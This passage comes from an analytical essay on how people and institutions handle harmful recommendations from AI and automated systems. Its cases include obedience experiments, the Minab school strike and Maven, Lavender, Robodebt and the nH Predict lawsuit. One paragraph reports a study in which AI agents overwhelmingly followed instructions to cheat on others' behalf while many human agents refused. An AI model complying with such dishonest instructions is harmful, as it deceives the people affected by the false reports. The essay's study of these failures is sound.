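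People also seem to discount an AI supervisor's good instructions. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024) reports experiments in which people complied less with advice to behave ethically when it came from an AI. They were less worried about what an AI would think of them, and compliance rose when the AI seemed more human. In terms of the decision model, AI supervisors may shift people's response bias without changing their sensitivity. Employees may ignore both "hide this defect" and "report this defect" more often without getting better at judging which to refuse.

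People resist less when the AI recommends something that already tempts them. The University of Cologne's *When AI Becomes an Accomplice* describes an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI or a person before deciding whether to be dishonest. Advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. A reviewer who is behind on her files is in a similar position when an AI recommends approval, because she already wants to approve.

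*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) uses a task designed at the University of Bonn and the University of Nottingham. Participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents, and one coin disappeared every second until they pressed "stop". The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one.

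Some participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others read that a fellow user of the recruitment website had. This made no difference to how many people followed the rule, which was 313 of 487 (64.3%) in the AI group and 313 of 490 (63.9%) in the other. Suri and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and ruled out a gap of more than 6.7 percentage points.

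People obeyed ChatGPT as often as they obeyed a fellow user, though they felt less close to it (3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale). Closeness to the rule setter did not significantly predict whether they followed the rule in the task, but it did predict their answers when Suri and colleagues asked what they would do if various shares of other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. In the AI group, 44% said they would follow the rule if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking it, and 74% if nearly everyone did. So a reviewer's willingness to hold a case may depend more on what she thinks her colleagues expect than on whether the recommendation came from software.

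The result does not contradict Lanz and colleagues' finding, because waiting for a plus sign has no moral content. Perhaps people follow a pointless rule from anyone but care who gives an instruction when following it would hurt somebody. Suri and colleagues suggest that ethically charged rules might produce a difference.

People also differ in how much they obey AI, which averages don't show. *When Humans Obey AI* introduces the Obedience to AI Scale, a ten-item questionnaire tested in six studies with 972 people. It measures how far someone regards AI as a legitimate authority and how readily they defer to it. In the last study, a GPT-4o chatbot acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a dice game. Those who scored higher on the scale cheated more.

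That result needs a comparison group. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on the "Dark Triad", a set of traits that includes manipulativeness and callousness, so they might cheat more even with no chatbot present. The study also had no human experimenter giving the same instruction, so it cannot show whether the AI's authority added anything. This evidence is too weak to justify an insurer using the scale to choose reviewers.

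When an instruction is openly wrong, people can be better at refusing it than the AI systems that might replace them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people told either a human or an AI agent how to report on their behalf. Both kinds of agent overwhelmingly followed requests for honesty. When asked to cheat fully, the AI agents overwhelmingly complied, while many of the human agents reported honestly, even though cheating would have earned them more. The study used older AI models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may behave differently. The human agents' refusals are direct evidence of the reluctance that Forethought counts as a check on power, at least when the sums of money are small and the instruction is plainly wrong.

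### An institution behind the AI

The AI system recommends Friday, but the claims reviewer's supervisor is human. The insurer bought the system, her manager tracks how often she disagrees with it, and both the insurer and the manager pay attention to her output. None of the experiments with AI supervisors were designed to vary whether a human organisation backed the AI's instruction, so they cannot show whether people would still be more willing to refuse an AI than a person when an organisation backs it.

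If people obey an AI supervisor less than a human one because it seems to have no mind and they don't fear its judgment, much of that difference would probably disappear when a manager reads the override figures, since a reviewer who thinks the software is mindless can still worry about her next appraisal.

Participants in the Bonn experiment who obeyed "ChatGPT" may have been cooperating with the researchers instead. University researchers presented the rule to the participants and paid them, regardless of who had chosen the rule. In earlier studies with the same task, where the researchers set the rule themselves, about 58% of people followed it.

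Being at work can itself make people more compliant. In an online experiment reported in *Feeling Obliged to Follow*, researchers prompted some of the 615 full-time employees to think about work and others to think about their private lives. The employees then received a rule that would benefit their organisation but might be unethical. Thinking about work increased compliance among people who readily accept differences in rank.

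Milgram's variations on his experiment suggest that the experimenter's presence affected obedience more than the institution's prestige. In a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, 19 of 40 people obeyed fully, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale and 20 of 40 when that version was rerun there with different actors. Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of the setting, even though textbooks often present the Bridgeport result as evidence that a prestigious setting increases obedience. Removing the experimenter from the room had a much clearer effect, although 15 of 40 people still went to 450 volts on recorded instructions. The tape recorder, like a claims system, had no mind, and participants knew that a researcher had left it for them.

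For the reviewer, the insurer's logo on the screen therefore probably matters less than a manager who backs the recommendation and watches what she does with it. An AI recommendation backed by the manager could even be harder to refuse than a direct order from him. If the order were his own, she could ask whether he knew about the fall, and he might change his mind, but if he tells her that the date comes from the system, she has nobody to persuade.

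An insurer or a university could test this by giving reviewers identical recommendations, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a colleague, and telling half of each group that their manager will see every hold. The files should include both harmful and sound recommendations. Suppose reviewers normally refuse about half of the harmful ones, and the AI label raises that rate by ten percentage points, but only when the manager won't see their holds. The test would then need around 780 independent decisions on harmful files in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

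## Case reports from military target review

The West Point cadets worked alone and identified aircraft within seconds. A strike on a fixed building goes through a much longer review by analysts, lawyers and commanders, any of whom may object. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a target that had passed this review turned out to be a primary school in the town of Minab. An analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the people who approved the strike.

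### How the military reviews a planned target

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists the six phases of targeting in American doctrine as (1) setting objectives, (2) developing targets, (3) analysing capabilities, (4) the commander's decision, (5) planning and carrying out the mission, and (6) assessing the result. Most chances to stop a strike come between the second phase and the fifth.

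| Step | What people check | Who can stop the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | What the site is, and whether it is a lawful military objective now | An analyst or targeting officer who finds that the record is wrong |
| Vetting (optional) | Whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate | Intelligence staff, by reporting that it is not |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Whether the strike is lawful, and how many civilians it may harm | A military lawyer or planner, by objecting to the commander |
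| Commander's approval | Whether to strike, and with which forces | The commander |
| Checks before launch | Whether anything has changed, usually 24 to 48 hours ahead | A reviewer who notices an anomaly and sends the target back |

Only the commander can decide alone whether to strike. Everyone else can escalate an objection but depends on a superior to act on it. A ship's crew that fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates has hardly any grounds for objecting, because the coordinates don't show whether the target is a school or a barracks.

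Five steps offer less protection than they seem to. If five people check a target independently and each notices half of all errors, only about 3% of errors get past them all. But if all five rely on the same database entry, and that entry wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, they may all approve the target. The lawyer will find it lawful, and the planner will expect few civilian deaths because he thinks the building is military and empty.

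The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are in doubt, they must presume that a building normally used as a school is civilian, but this presumption protects the pupils only if someone in the chain knows that the building is a school.

### More targets in less time

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the main American software for planning strikes. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Staff can now do in minutes what used to take hours or days.

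American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. That is about one every 86 seconds, though staff had prepared target lists in advance and many people worked at once. By 11 March the number was 5,500, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

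Such speed can leave reviewers little time for each target. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day. If they receive 100 targets a day, they have 48 minutes for each, but if they receive 1,000, they have less than five. More errors would get through even if the reviewers stayed just as accurate. If 1% of targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, they would miss an average of one wrong target every five days at 100 targets a day, and two every day at 1,000.

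Reviewers could use the hours that software saves to check targets. Albergotti notes that computer vision can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes, and that reviewers commonly ask for this comparison when they notice an anomaly. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one at Minab.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the military already had the building on record but had misunderstood what it was.

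### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were lawful targets. The school building had once been part of the navy's base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and the school gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

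American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during morning lessons. Just Security counts three missiles, though Erfan's account mentions only two. Just Security also reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first explosion, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone assessed the first hit before releasing the other missiles, which might have been a last chance to stop.

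Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, most of them children, and state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults. Just Security puts the total at at least 165. Bloomberg reported at least 123 dead children, and the Los Angeles Times an estimated 120.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the school building as military. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, used the DIA's data to set the coordinates. When DIA data is old, officers should check it against recent imagery from another agency, but The New York Times notes that people sometimes skip verification in the opening days of a war.

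An analyst had spotted the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

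In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the analyst had epistemic access but only a pseudo-option. An analyst could write down the right answer in the place provided for such observations without changing what a commander would read seven years later. The analyst needed a way to suspend the database entry until somebody had looked at it, and a reply confirming that this had happened. A better explanation of the target would not have solved this problem.

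### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Officers did have one sign that the record might be wrong. CNN reported in July that the software they used to develop targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency". A later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to senior commanders rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. Two of the sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

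Most military sites probably stay military, so if most of the old entries carried such a warning, it was not much more informative than the banner on every claims file. The chance that a given site had become a school may have been too small to justify cancelling the strike.

But the commanders could also have escalated by sending the flagged targets back for a check, which would have taken little time. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare an old image with a new one, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, which 32 analysts can finish in one eight-hour shift. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. Even so, buildings do not move, so commanders could have struck the verified targets first and left the others for later, though they would have lost some surprise.

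By then the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one, Bloomberg reported in September. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. At 15 minutes per target, the one person left at CENTCOM would have needed more than 31 shifts to check 1,000 targets. Still, current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

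Skilled targeting staff were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

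### Human error and reliance on AI

Officials involved in an unpublished internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Some people at CENTCOM reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. If so, they showed automation bias by omission, taking the lack of an alert as evidence that the intelligence was sound.

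Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Palantir's answer may describe the earlier product fairly, but if so, the misunderstanding looks worse, because staff were counting on a check that the software did not perform. A line on the screen reading "Age of intelligence: not checked" would have been easy to add.

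Reports in March had suggested that AI was probably not the cause. The New York Times wrote that investigators had examined AI models and other software, but that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The sources expected the compound to have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, whereas AI was mostly helping to identify unknown or moving targets.

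The March reports mainly cover how the school became a target. AI probably did not choose it, because the military had classified the site long before Maven existed. The September report adds a compatible account of why nobody removed it. The software may have contributed to that failure, because it let staff move faster and some of them trusted it to catch mistakes. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI, overstates AI's role in findings that give at least as much weight to old intelligence and missing staff. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but offers no evidence that the school was one of them.

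A similar mistake happened without any such software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA, using old maps, mistook the building for an arms agency's headquarters. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some staff at Minab seem to have relied on a program.

Most of these accounts of Minab come from unnamed officials, who may prefer explanations that blame another office. The full inquiry could resolve some of the disagreements. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted its findings to CENTCOM in April, and in May the head of CENTCOM said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts an October Bloomberg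 report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no publication until after the elections of 3 November. The findings still appeared to be unpublished in early December.

The delay has also kept lessons from people who could use them. Cohen reports that CENTCOM restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still launching strikes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. One of Cohen's sources said the two could have been done at the same time.

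### Lavender and the USS Vincennes

The commanders at Minab skipped a check. Officers using Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, did check its output, but it is disputed whether their checks were useful. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, put the system's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

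Six officers' accounts cannot establish what happened in every unit, and a rule requiring independent examination is weak evidence that people followed it. A record of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence than either. If Abraham's sources are right, giving officers more time for the same check would not have helped much, because confirming that someone is male catches the error when the system has picked out a woman, but not when it has confused a militant with another man of the same name.

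According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. But Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, uses the same event as an example of automation bias. She writes that Aegis showed the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and that the crew accepted this despite contrary data.

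The US Navy's 1988 inquiry helps explain the contradiction. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending, and one reported a military code. The system's measurements were right, and the fighter label seems to have come from the crew's mistaken reports. This supports Kahn and colleagues more than Crootof, although a sailor who saw only the label would have had wrong information on the screen. The crew needed to compare the label with the altitude, and telling them to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have done little good.

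### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases like these cannot show whether AI has made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, has tried to find out by studying Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

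| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The actual increase was 54. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

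The comparison also cannot isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare strikes with and without AI.

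Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who promised it would, but it is not evidence that Maven increased harm. The figures also contain no information about review, because a count of strikes leaves out every suggestion that an officer refused.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria that shows how a correct detection can lead to a harmful decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. He said he had been going home with them after a day's work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

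Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it, and 99% confidence in the detection would not have helped him determine that. He had much less time than the planners of the Minab strike, and a vehicle driving near a raid could have been a real threat. A display could still have made clear that the detection did not cover the occupants, for example with the words "Vehicle detected, occupants unknown".

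### Approval and control

The Pentagon usually says that people remain in charge. According to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes. But in September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

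The testimony is expert opinion, but the Minab strike supports it. Cooper's statement can be entirely true of that strike, because human commanders had full power to say no. But they approved a database entry about a base that had stopped using the building about a decade earlier. A bill introduced in July would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That might not have saved the school, because the DIA's old database was a non-AI source. Requiring a recent image of every target, whatever its source, would have addressed the problem more directly.

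Cases like Minab are good evidence of where a doubt got lost. In Minab, it was lost between two databases and again when commanders bypassed a warning. Larger collections of cases can also show which failures are common. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. But even a collection that large can't show how often target review succeeds, because reporters and investigators seldom hear about a school that somebody removed from a target list in time.

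Two commands could each receive 20 wrong targets in a year, with reviewers stopping 19 in the first and 4 in the second. A journalist who investigated one deadly strike from each could write two equally damning articles, although the reviewers' hit rates would be 95% and 20%. To tell the commands apart, the Pentagon would have to record every target that reviewers removed, with the reason, and have someone check whether each removal was correct. It could also plant known errors, as the insurer might with closed files, but only in exercises without weapons.

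## Inquiries into agencies and insurers whose staff applied automated decisions

At Minab, an analyst's note never reached the people who could act on it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials and lawyers warned within their departments that an automated calculation was probably unlawful, but the government kept using it until November 2019. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could summon witnesses and demand documents.

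Robodebt used a fixed rule that anyone could work through with a calculator, not machine learning. It still matters for people who carry out AI decisions because staff had to act on the results. Nobody needed a better explanation of how the system worked, and many people could see what was wrong with it, so the case shows what can happen after someone has found a good reason to refuse.

### How income averaging produced false debts

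The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. By law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme instead took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights.

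Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, reports no earnings and correctly receives A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The software averages her A$26,000 income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If someone earning that much is entitled to only A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits. It sends her a debt notice for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

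The same calculation would be correct for a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, hid it, and claimed the full benefit for half the year. Both people have the same annual total, so averaging gives the same result for each, and the department would need their payslips to distinguish them. Averaging was therefore a reasonable way to choose whose records to check, but the department used it as proof. People who could not find payslips from years earlier had little evidence to dispute it.

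Some people also received a penalty, which by law required evidence that they had failed to report a change in income. Officials seem to have assumed that any debt produced by averaging was enough evidence. In a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he said the unlawful claims totalled more than A$1.7 billion and were made against about 433,000 people.

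### Where the objections went

The first objections came before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that his department would not support the proposal because averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Two months later his colleague Murray Kimber said the plan would require a change in the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* lists these and other warnings. At Human Services, a director named Jason Ryman also had reservations, but felt he only had time to push the proposal forward.

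Social Services had legal advice that supported Mason. The broadcaster SBS reported that Cameron Brown, a former director there, told the Royal Commission the advice was "black and white". But Lisa Keeling, a lawyer at the department, later found no evidence that anyone had shared it with Human Services before the scheme started. Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful. The proposal that reached Cabinet that year stated that no new legislation was needed.

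By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and people who worked on it were also raising doubts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 describing how the scheme was producing wrong debts. In January a departmental lawyer named Gladman told a more senior lawyer that the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get urgent advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023). This was the right kind of escalation because he only had to show that someone better placed should look at the scheme, not prove that it was unlawful. The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, gave an opinion against averaging in September 2019, more than two and a half years later.

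*Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the blame on the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. Ministers could then maintain that the scheme was lawful because nobody had formally advised them otherwise. The way the departments asked for advice made this easier. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how lawyers at Social Services sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging when others were already questioning it. A lawyer asked for the best argument for a scheme can provide it without mentioning that it is a bad argument. In August 2018, an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not lawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

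### Why outside checks did not stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, investigated the robodebt scheme in 2017. Richard Glenn, the acting ombudsman, decided not to comment on whether it was legal. He told the Royal Commission that his team had been concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Commission found at least seven reasons why he should have doubted the scheme's legality, including that his own staff were unconvinced by the advice from Social Services.

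Glenn treated uncertainty about the law as a reason to say nothing, though in the decision model it is often a reason to escalate. He could have reported that the legal position was unclear and recommended that the departments get an independent opinion, without taking a side himself. His silence also allowed the government to point to an investigation that had not found the scheme unlawful.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal, so his reasoning never reached a higher court, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The government had also counted on the recovered money in its budget, so anyone who suspended the scheme would have had to explain the shortfall.

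Human Services could have kept the averaging but sent a debt notice only after seeing payslips or asking the employer. It would still have recovered much of the money from people who had hidden their earnings, without demanding money from the woman who lost her job. But a compliance officer could correct only the file she was handling, while the heads of the two departments and their ministers had the power to change the rule. They dropped the rule in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and when the government was about to concede a Federal Court case brought by one of the people it had pursued.

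### What the nH Predict plaintiffs allege

The invented claims office closely resembles the one that plaintiffs describe in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with past patients. The suit concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mostly to older people.

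The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the projections, whether or not the patient needed more care.

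These allegations rely heavily on reporting by the medical news site STAT, whose journalists obtained internal documents and spoke to employees. STAT (2023) reported that naviHealth staff complained in 2021 that managers were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, including for some patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections. If the reports are accurate, these employees had a reason to object and a way to escalate, but managers kept refusing their requests.

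The suit's best-known claim, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", is misleading. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a number that comes from a study of a different insurance market. If 1,000 patients were denied cover, two appealed and both won, the other 998 denials could all be right or all be wrong. Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, according to Potter, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for care and won more than 80% of those appeals. Roughly one denial in ten was therefore reversed, which is worrying, but that figure covers all insurers and all kinds of care.

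### UnitedHealth's answer and the state of the case

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations about targets and discipline. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals, may approve a longer stay but not deny one. If a coordinator cannot tell whether the stay is medically necessary, UnitedHealth says the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

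According to the company, coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review. This could still affect who loses cover, because a patient reviewed on the sixteenth day could be refused earlier than one reviewed a week later, even if the physician never sees the prediction. In at least one case, described by STAT reporters Ross and Herman, a physician did refer to the prediction: a naviHealth medical director cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified. That patient had a different insurer, and the physician may have had other grounds, so it remains unclear how UnitedHealth's own patients were treated.

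The two sides' accounts of the coordinators are more compatible than they seem, since a coordinator could have full authority to approve a longer stay and still expect to lose her job if she did so too often. The best evidence would be the company's records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined her. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over such documents for coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017 (*Order*, 2026). They should allow a comparison of the periods before and after UnitedHealth began using the tool, nH Predict, in July 2019. The court did not require the company to produce the tool's source code, and it postponed deciding whether the tool determines coverage.

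No court has yet found that the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. As of mid-September 2026, the docket kept by Georgetown Law showed no ruling on the merits or on whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial, but the court has since moved at least one earlier deadline.

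Even a verdict may not establish whether coordinators could refuse the AI's recommendations. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The company could win because a physician signed every denial, even if coordinators were afraid to approve longer stays.

The court cites the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The insurer handed management of this care to naviHealth when it adopted nH Predict, so either change could have caused the increase. In a July 2026 letter to the company, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that insurers had looked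 for ways to deny more of this expensive care. If so, the tool may have served a policy the company would have pursued anyway.

### How a 1% target would work

A target like the alleged one would penalise corrective and detrimental overrides alike, because it counts only days. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each. That is 1,700 days in total, so a one per cent margin is 17 days. If she keeps ten patients for five extra days each because they need the care, she is 50 days over. She can then meet the target only if other patients leave a total of 33 days earlier than predicted, which gives her a reason to hurry their discharge.

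She would also often miss the target through bad luck. If individual stays typically differ from an accurate prediction by about ten days, the total for 100 patients will typically differ from the projected total by about 100 days. However good her judgment was, she would land within 17 days of the projection only about one time in seven.

For a company with 100,000 patients, the same variation would come to about 0.2% of the total. A company-wide target of 1% could therefore be a sensible check on whether the predictions are accurate on average. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which carries STAT's account of its reporting, describes the 1% as an overall target, but adds that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or face dismissal. A gap between predicted and actual stays can mean that either the staff or the tool is wrong. An employer who disciplines staff for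 the gap assumes that the staff are wrong, and will then have fewer overrides that could reveal the tool's mistakes.

### Two objections that succeeded

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, stopped a single harmful recommendation. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that his hospital's software flagged a patient for possible sepsis, and the protocol required a large dose of fluids immediately. Hart examined the patient and realised that the patient was on dialysis and that so much fluid could be dangerous. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. A doctor nearby then intervened, and the patient received fluids slowly instead.

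Hart's examination of the patient was necessary, but it was not enough to persuade his supervisor. The doctor had the authority to change the treatment and was close enough to do it in time. As in the version of Milgram's experiment where two experimenters disagreed, Hart could refuse one authority by siding with another. The hospital still had the same software and protocol afterwards, so the next nurse might have had to depend on a doctor overhearing.

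UnitedHealth's staff helped change a rule, but only after some of them had gone to journalists. Employees told STAT about internal restrictions that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from entering rehabilitation. STAT, citing a current employee and internal documents, reported that managers abruptly told clinical reviewers in early November 2023 to stop following the restrictions and use more of their own discretion.

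By then the site had been publishing stories about the company for months, members of Congress were asking questions, and the federal agency that runs Medicare was about to start auditing insurers' denials. This pressure plausibly explains the change, though the timing does not prove it. In 2021 managers could reject a complaint with no obvious consequence for the company. Two years later, an auditor might have asked them to justify the same rules. The success was partial, because UnitedHealth dropped the restrictions but kept nH Predict. The company says its coordinators still use the tool during nursing stays, though in May 2023 they stopped using it to review admission requests.

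### The four cases compared

| | Who saw the harm | What they were told | What objecting cost them | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
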